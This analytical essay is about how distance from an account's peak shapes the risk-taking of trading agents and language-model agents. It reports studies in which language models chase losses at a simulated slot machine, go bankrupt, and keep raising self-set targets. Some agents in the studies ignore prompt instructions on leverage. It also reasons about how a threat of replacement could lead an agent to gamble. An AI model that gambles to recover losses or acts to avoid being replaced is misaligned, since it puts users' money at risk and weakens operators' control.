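At 104 with 250 days left, doubling the moves raises the expected reward more than sixfold. With ten days left, the agent needs moves five times as large to have the same chance of a reward as it had with 250 days left. An agent that follows this formula would therefore take more and more risk as the episode nears its end.

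Removing the end of the episode wouldn't solve the problem. In Panageas and Westerfield's model, the manager's contract never ends, and he limits his exposure because each fee he takes leaves the fund slightly below its new high-water mark. The trading agent's reward isn't deducted from its account, so the account stays at its peak, where any further gain earns more reward.

The calculation for the manager needs only this change. Suppose the agent has a fixed limit on its exposure, low enough to keep its total reward finite. At a ratio X of account to peak H, its future rewards are worth

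H · X^η/(η − 1),

with η above 1 instead of below it. The curve bends upwards, so the agent always does best at its largest allowed exposure, whatever its distance from the peak. With a discount of 1% a day, the asset from the earlier examples and no borrowing, η is about 10.5, and an account 20% below its peak is worth only a tenth as much to the agent as one at its peak.

### Best-so-far rewards outside trading

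Designers use the same kind of reward in other tasks, where it makes more sense. The agent in *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides the points of a network into two groups and looks for the division with the highest score. It earns a reward only when it finds a better division than any before, and it isn't penalized for moving to a worse one, because the designers want it to keep exploring. The agent's state includes how far the current score is below the best.

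Unlike a trader, who can't go back and sell at the peak price, the program can save the best solution it finds. If the agent reaches a score of 130 and then drops to 104, the user still gets the 130. Drug discovery is like the network task in this respect. Only the best molecule matters, so Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to maximise the highest reward along its path.

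*To the Max* (2024) gives another example of the free bet, in which an agent that has already had a reward of 6 can safely risk getting 0 next because its maximum stays at 6. An agent facing the same choice that has not yet earned anything might do better with the safe option. The best action therefore depends on the highest reward so far, so the paper's method adds this number to the state.

The timing of rewards changes how far ahead these agents look. *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes agents that are rewarded for each improvement as they make it. Discounting future rewards more heavily makes them more short-sighted, and in the extreme case they consider only the next step. The network agent has a related problem, because after early progress it may find no new best solution, and so earn no reward, for the rest of the episode.

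The reference point can also be a percentile of the agent's own recent results, as in *Ranked Reward* (2018), where an agent earns +1 for beating that target and −1 for falling short. The target falls when recent results get worse, so it is within reach again after a bad period. The agent earns the same reward however far it beats the target, so a trading agent with this reward would have reason to bet just enough to pass it, whereas one that earns the whole gain above its peak would bet as much as it could.

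### A barrier that overrides the agent

A designer can also leave the peak out of the reward and block trades that would take the account too far below it. Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to imitate a mixture of five trading strategies and then to earn returns on its own. Before each trade, a separate program forecasts the account's next value and calculates the account's buffer, the maximum allowed drawdown minus the current one. If it predicts that the buffer will shrink by more than a tenth, it replaces the trade with the closest one that stays within that limit.

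The forecast assumes that each share will return its average for the past 20 days minus one standard deviation. For one asset with daily average return μ and daily volatility σ, the largest exposure allowed is

0.1/(σ − μ) × (account − floor)/account.

This is a drawdown floor with a position proportional to the surplus, as in Grossman and Zhou's rule, but with a much larger multiple. For the asset with a 5% excess return and 20% volatility, the multiple is about 8, compared with 1.25 for the Kelly strategy. Under a 20% drawdown limit, the largest allowed exposure is 1.6 at the peak, 0.9 after a 10% drawdown and 0.5 after 15%. The limit wouldn't constrain an agent that can't borrow until it was about 9% below its peak, after which it would have to cut its position with each further loss. If volatility doubled, the allowed exposure would roughly halve.

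The barrier program uses the account's peak value, but the agent's state, as listed, does not include it. The agent therefore proposes the same trade whether its account is at a record high or close to the drawdown limit, and only the barrier program distinguishes the two cases.

Orra and colleagues tested the agent on 30 shares in each of four markets from January 2024 to September 2025, averaging five training runs:

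| Market | Agent's return | Agent's maximum drawdown | Buy-and-hold return | Buy-and-hold maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.0% | 18.0% | 30.6% | 15.9% |
| United Kingdom | 64.2% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 17.3% |
| India | 34.1% | 15.2% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Taiwan | 106.8% | 28.4% | 51.4% | 33.8% |

They also removed the barrier and kept everything else the same. On the American shares, the maximum drawdown rose from 18.0% to 25.9%, while the return fell only from 54.0% to 53.0%. This is the clearest evidence in these trading studies that a drawdown rule reduced an agent's drawdown. But it comes from one market over 21 months, and a limit may reduce returns only when the market falls sharply and then recovers quickly.

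The barrier didn't guarantee much in Taiwan, where the drawdown was 28.4%. Orra and colleagues tried limits from 5% to 20% on the American shares, so either they set a looser limit for Taiwan or the barrier failed there. It could fail if a calm month made the forecast too optimistic, or if the cap on the agent's daily share trades kept it from selling fast enough.

The reward can also impose a hard limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues in which the agent sees how much of its risk budget is left and receives a reward of minus infinity once it exceeds the budget. The paper instead uses a bounded penalty, which is easier to analyse mathematically. With a bounded penalty, a large enough expected profit can make it worthwhile for a trader to exceed the limit.

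### Risk as a function of distance from the peak

None of these trading studies reports how much risk the agent took at each distance below its peak. Duong and Huynh come closest, reporting that their agent's average exposure was 0.43 when the VIX was high and 0.88 when it was low. A high VIX often coincides with a drawdown, but the fixed rule also cuts exposure when the VIX is high, so these averages don't show what the agent learned from the drawdown term.

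You also can't tell from an agent's maximum drawdown how it responds to losses. The drawdown can be small because the agent always holds small positions, because it cuts its position after losses, or because it gambled and won.

Duong and Huynh's simulator already tracks the drawdown and the position at each step, so they could easily plot one against the other. They could also isolate the effect of drawdown more cleanly than anyone can with a hedge fund. Their agent takes its drawdown as an input, so they could show it the same market day several times with the drawdown set to 0, 10% and 20%, and see how its chosen position changes.

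An agent trained without any reference to a peak would make a useful comparison. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose a reward that penalises downside deviation, which measures the size of losing days regardless of their order. Ten daily losses of 1% followed by ten gains of 1% give the same downside deviation as alternating losses and gains, but the maximum drawdown is 9.6% in the first case and about 1.1% in the second. This reward gives an agent no reason to act differently below its peak, so if its risk still changed with the drawdown, the cause would have to be something else, such as the state of the market.

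## Language-model agents that trade or manage a budget

A language-model agent usually has no reward formula with a drawdown term. A program sends the model a prompt containing instructions and the state of the account, then carries out the trade or payment the model names in its reply. A past peak can affect such an agent if the prompt includes it or if the program acts on it. These models learn from human writing, so they may also reproduce human habits such as trying to win back a loss.

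### Slot machines and loss chasing

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average and the best decision was to stop at once. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose a stake from $5 to $100 each round. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, spread over 32 different prompts:

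| Model | Bankrupt with fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt when choosing the stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Part of the gap follows from the rules, because a $100 bet can bankrupt a player in one round, while $10 bets take at least ten losing rounds. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a comparison in which three of the models either had to bet $70 every round or could bet any amount up to $70. The models that could choose bet $21 to $48 on average but kept playing for longer, and they went bankrupt more often (40% against 0% with fixed bets, 56% against 2%, and 62% against 20%).

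The bankruptcies seem to come from choosing the stake again after a loss. LLaMA went bankrupt in 5% of games when it picked its stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake each round under the same $70 limit.

It is less clear how much the models raised their bets after losing. Lee and colleagues report that the stake, as a share of the balance, rose by 58% on average after one loss and by 28% after one win. But the measure counts every fall in that share as zero, and the share rises when the balance shrinks even if the stake stays the same. A player with $100 could toss a coin before each round to choose between a $10 and a $20 stake. His results would not affect his choices, yet the measure would show an average rise of about 40% after a loss and 17% after a win. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a shrinking balance raises the share, and they describe the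 measure as one of risk exposure. The models probably raised their bets in response to losses by much less than 58%.

Phrases about recovering losses became more common in the written reasoning of five of the six models when they could choose their stakes. With $70 left, GPT-4o-mini wrote in one reply that it would "aim for a target amount of $100". The slot-machine prompt repeats the initial funds of $100 in every round, which may be why the models so often wrote about getting back to that sum. It also lists the past rounds, so a model whose balance had gone from 100 to 120 and then to 55 could work out that its peak was 120. The experiment can't show whether the peak affected the models' choices.

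Asking a model to set its own target also increased risk. In a second game, where the model chose among three losing gambles and a safe exit, the share of bankruptcies rose from about 19% to 36%. The targets weren't reliable stopping points, because the model raised its target during play in almost half of these games. In the slot-machine game, an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen stakes in every model that received it. All six models are small or several generations old, so the rates may be quite different for the models companies now use.

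In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine under one of three personas. The rich persona had $10,000 and was told to preserve its wealth. It played 1.1 rounds on average. The poor persona had $50 and was told to take calculated risks. It averaged 37.4 rounds out of a possible 50. Dubedy interprets this as consistent with prospect theory, with the poor persona trying to escape a loss. But the personas' instructions differed as well as their balances, and neither persona had lost anything before the game began. The difference in play is probably due more to obedience to the prompt than to reference points.

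In simulated share markets, the purchase price affects these agents much as it affects people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that they sold winning shares more readily than losing ones, even after allowing for the agents' price expectations. Instructions can strengthen such habits. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), 16 strongly loss-averse agents were more likely to keep their trading style after a loss than 16 weakly loss-averse ones, though the effect was weaker with DeepSeek's model than with the others.

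### A live account that has no record of its peak

In the autumn of 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with real money, in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to ForkLog (2025), Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro with $5,445, Grok 4 with $4,208 and GPT-5 with $4,126.

In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received market data and its account information every two or three minutes. The example prompts include the total return since the start, the account value, the open positions and the Sharpe ratio, but not the highest account value so far. The models also had no access to their earlier decisions or account states.

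The Claude account, which Nof1 uses as its example, was worth $12,296 on 20 October and ended at $5,799, at least 53% below its peak. Its prompt would have shown the same total return of −42% if the account had fallen straight from $10,000 to $5,799. Only the Sharpe ratio, which depends on the whole series of returns, would have reflected the earlier high. Claude could hardly have gambled to get back to its peak, because the prompt left it out.

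Nof1 publishes the models' prompts and replies, which allow a rough calculation of risk. On 19 October, with the account at $10,259, Claude bought Bitcoin futures that brought its total positions to about 7.7 times the account's value. The next day, after a gain of 20%, its positions were 7.4 times the account's value. Anyone could continue this calculation through the later losses to see whether exposure rose or shrank while the account was below its peak.

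One run of each model would still be weak evidence. Nof1 says that rankings changed from run to run in its tests. Jim Moran, a blogger who co-founded a financial-data company, thinks most such contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2026). A follow-up contest, which Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12%, lasted two weeks (ForkLog, December 2025).

Other trading tests report maximum drawdowns, which are as hard to interpret as those of the trained trading agents. In *StockBench* (2025), the best agents had maximum drawdowns of 11% to 14% over four months, compared with 15.2% for buying and holding. An investor who kept three-quarters of her money in the same shares and the rest in cash would have had a drawdown of about 11.4% without reacting to anything. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4.1-nano lost 6.5% of its starting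 money in one episode, with a maximum drawdown of 36% along the way. It may have lost 36% and then gained 46%, or the gain may have come first. The agent might have gambled after a loss in the first case but not in the second.

### Settings and programmed limits

The largest record of such agents suggests that their risk depends mostly on settings. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two groups of agents that their own laboratory ran. In one group, 500 to 599 agents traded futures between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Users set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step added about 0.4 to the leverage the agent chose for a position. Barton and colleagues found no comparable effect from recent profit and loss.

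The typical agent thus seems to behave like the long-horizon manager who keeps his exposure constant below the high-water mark, although it does so because of a setting and not to protect future fees. The comparison is loose because leverage applies to a single position, and an agent can also change its risk by opening more or larger positions. Recent profit and loss also differs from distance from a peak, since an agent may have made money this week and still be 30% below its peak.

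Using the same leverage regardless of volatility can be dangerous. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, although the most volatile sixth of positions had almost six times the volatility of the calmest sixth. Lenders forcibly closed 4.3% of positions in the most volatile sixth and 0.7% in the calmest.

In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied how trading agents behave after losses. They work for Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents, and tested four of the company's agents over 2,627 positions, 82% of them simulated. Each position had a stop, a price at which the program closes it to limit the loss. The agents passed if they set their stops no wider after one or two losses than after a win and didn't trade more often after losing. Naja and colleagues report that the declared risk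 stayed stable.

The amount at risk, however, depends on the size of the position as well as the stop. A position of $1,000 with a 1% stop risks $10, and a position of $2,000 with the same stop risks $20. An agent could therefore double its bets after each loss and still pass the test on stops. The 29% drawdown in the study's summary is for the Bitcoin price, not the agents' accounts. A configuration setting also disabled the programmed automatic stops from 13 to 25 August 2026, while Hygentra moved to new infrastructure.

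Few academic systems have hard limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed published designs and found none that enforced position limits or forced sales. One of them, FinMem, switches to a different risk mode after its performance declines, but it has no drawdown at which it must stop.

### When many agents make the same trade

In the other group that Barton and colleagues studied, Qwen3-235B managed 3,505 accounts that traded real money in 12 small cryptocurrencies for three weeks in early 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. The researchers also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two accounts' holdings, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

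The agents' prompts may explain much of this. The futures agents' prompts listed nine assets, including the three with the largest gains. Nearly half of the agents' purchases were from this list, compared with about 9% if they had picked at random among the available assets. They chose the third-largest gainer, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-largest, which wasn't.

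The same model can also make different choices in the same situation. In a replay that presented past market situations three times each and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in at least 90%. *TrustTrade* (2026) likewise found that agents often made different decisions in identical market conditions. These random differences would spread trades out, unless a shared list or a sudden price move pushes the agents the same way.

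A drawdown limit could make agents sell together even if their models reason differently. Suppose a thousand agents buy a token in the same hour and their programs sell everything after a 20% drawdown. Their accounts have the same peak, so they all sell at the same price. If they had bought at different prices over a month, their peaks and sales would be spread out. The risk of a joint sale therefore depends on how similar the accounts' histories are, as well as how similar the models are.

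### Accounts that rise, accounts with bills and budgets that only fall

A trading account's peak can rise at any time, and a drawdown from it measures lost money. A drawdown means something different in a business account or a spending budget.

Several research groups now test language models by letting them run a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent operates a vending machine. The tasks are simple, but performance often deteriorated over long periods. Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates up to four online shops, and *AutoVend* (2026) covers vending at several sites. These simulations usually measure success by the accumulated balance, which does not show how the agent behaved after a bad month.

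A business has to spend money before it earns any. Suppose a shop's cash peaks at 1,000, and it then spends 300 on stock that it expects to sell for 450. Its cash is now 30% below the peak, although the shop has lost nothing if the stock is worth what it cost. A 20% drawdown limit on cash would prevent the purchase. A drawdown limit for a business agent therefore has to count stock and unpaid bills as well as cash.

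Running costs create a second difference. If the shop pays 20 a day in rent and fees, ten days without sales bring it to a 20% drawdown, even if the agent makes no mistake. Grossman and Zhou's investor can wait in cash near her floor for as long as she likes, but a shop with 820 left and a floor of 800 has one day. Because doing nothing guarantees a breach, the limit gives the agent a reason to try something risky before then, such as a large order on credit.

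A pure spending budget has no income. If an agent receives 100 to buy computing time and data for a research task, the peak balance is always 100, and the drawdown is the percentage spent. A 20% drawdown limit then lets the agent spend at most 20, leaving 80 unused. On a trading account the floor would rise with each new high, but here it stays at 80. The limit is therefore a spending cap, and it would be clearer to state it as one.

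A penalty on drawdown does more harm because it can deter the agent from doing worthwhile tasks. Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 and can complete ten tasks that cost 10 each and are worth 14 each to the user, who gets back any unspent money. Doing all ten creates a surplus of 40. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward for each unit of new drawdown in its balance, each task adds 4 to the reward and subtracts 5, so the best policy is to do nothing and return the 100.

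A charge for every day below the peak leads to delay instead. At 0.05 a day for each unit below the peak, over ten days, the agent gets the following reward:

| When the agent does all ten tasks | Surplus for the user | Total charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Last day | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user probably wants the work early, but this objective rewards waiting until the last day. A better check on a spending budget compares money spent with work done. An agent that has spent 60 of a budget of 100 is on course if it has finished six of its ten tasks, but will probably run out of money if it has finished only two.

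### Naming a record, a floor or a dismissal

Operators can also include a peak in the agent's instructions. The experiments with language models didn't test such instructions, so what follows is inference from the models of managers and investors in earlier sections.

Suppose an agent manages an account that stands at 104, its record is 130, and the agent is told to get back to the record balance by Friday. If only reaching 130 counts, the best plan with fair bets is to keep betting until the account reaches 130 or is empty. The agent could start by betting 26, then bet 52 if it loses. The plan succeeds 80% of the time, because fair bets don't change the average balance of 104, and 104 is 80% of 130. The other 20% of the time, the account ends with nothing. The instruction doesn't mention risk, but it rewards doubling up after a loss.

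The doubled bankruptcy rate among models that set their own targets also suggests this, though those targets weren't past peaks. The models also tended to raise their targets, which suggests another danger. An agent told to beat its record balance faces a higher target after every success, so it never reaches a point where it may stop.

A floor has the opposite effect if the agent obeys it. A floor of 97.5 would rule out even the first bet of 26. But an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. Barton and colleagues required agents to work out how far the price would have to move before the lender closed their position. The agents that did so took positions of the same size as the others, and lenders closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for the other agents. A program that rejects orders beyond the limit would work regardless of how the model reasons.

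The effect of a threat such as "we will replace you if the account falls below 91" depends on the agent's objective. If the objective covers all future profit from the account, the agent would lose that profit if dismissed, so the best policy is to cut risk as the account falls, as it is for a manager with no outside payoff. If the task ends tomorrow, there is little future profit to protect. If the operator would simply restart the agent with a new account of 130, an account at 92 is worth less to the agent than the one it would get by failing, so the objective would reward a gamble, as it does for the trader who can buy a new account for 150.

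### A test with equal balances and different peaks

An experiment could separate the effect of the peak from everything else that changes after a loss. Each agent would start with 100 and read a list of 14 past bets of 10 at even money, seven won and seven lost. Its balance would be 100 whatever the order of the bets, but the order would set the peak. A list that starts with five wins and then five losses gives a peak of 150, while one that alternates losses and wins throughout, starting with a loss, gives a peak of 100. Every list would end with the same four results (loss, win, loss, win), so that the agent couldn't be reacting to a recent streak.

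The experimenter then offers one more bet with a 55% chance of winning an amount equal to the stake, and lets the agent choose any stake from 0 to 100. The theories in earlier sections predict quite different choices:

| Peak in the history | Drawdown | Stake if the agent measures losses from the peak | Stake for the fastest growth | Stake with a floor at 60% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
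| 130 | 23% | 30 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 33% | 50 | 10 | 1 |

The first stake column uses Tversky and Kahneman's value function without probability weighting. The other two use the Kelly strategy, which here stakes 10% of the balance or 10% of the surplus above the floor. A favourable bet works better than a fair one, because an agent that would stake 10 at its peak can stake either more or less after a drawdown.

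A history with five losses followed by five wins would be a useful control. Its peak is 100, but the balance once fell to 50, so it would show whether agents react to an old low instead of an old high. The experimenter could also give only the current balance, without the list, or state the record balance in the instructions. These variants would show whether the agent notices a peak unprompted or only when told about it.

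Because models often give different answers to the same prompt, each history needs many separate runs. If the stakes have a standard deviation of about 15 across runs, the average of 100 runs is typically off by about 1.5, which is precise enough to distinguish an average stake of 10 from one of 15.

None of these studies included this test. Lee and colleagues came closest, but in their games the balance, the peak and the recent results all changed together. They also change together in real trading records, including Nof1's, and so does the market. Those records could still give a first estimate of exposure at each distance from the peak.
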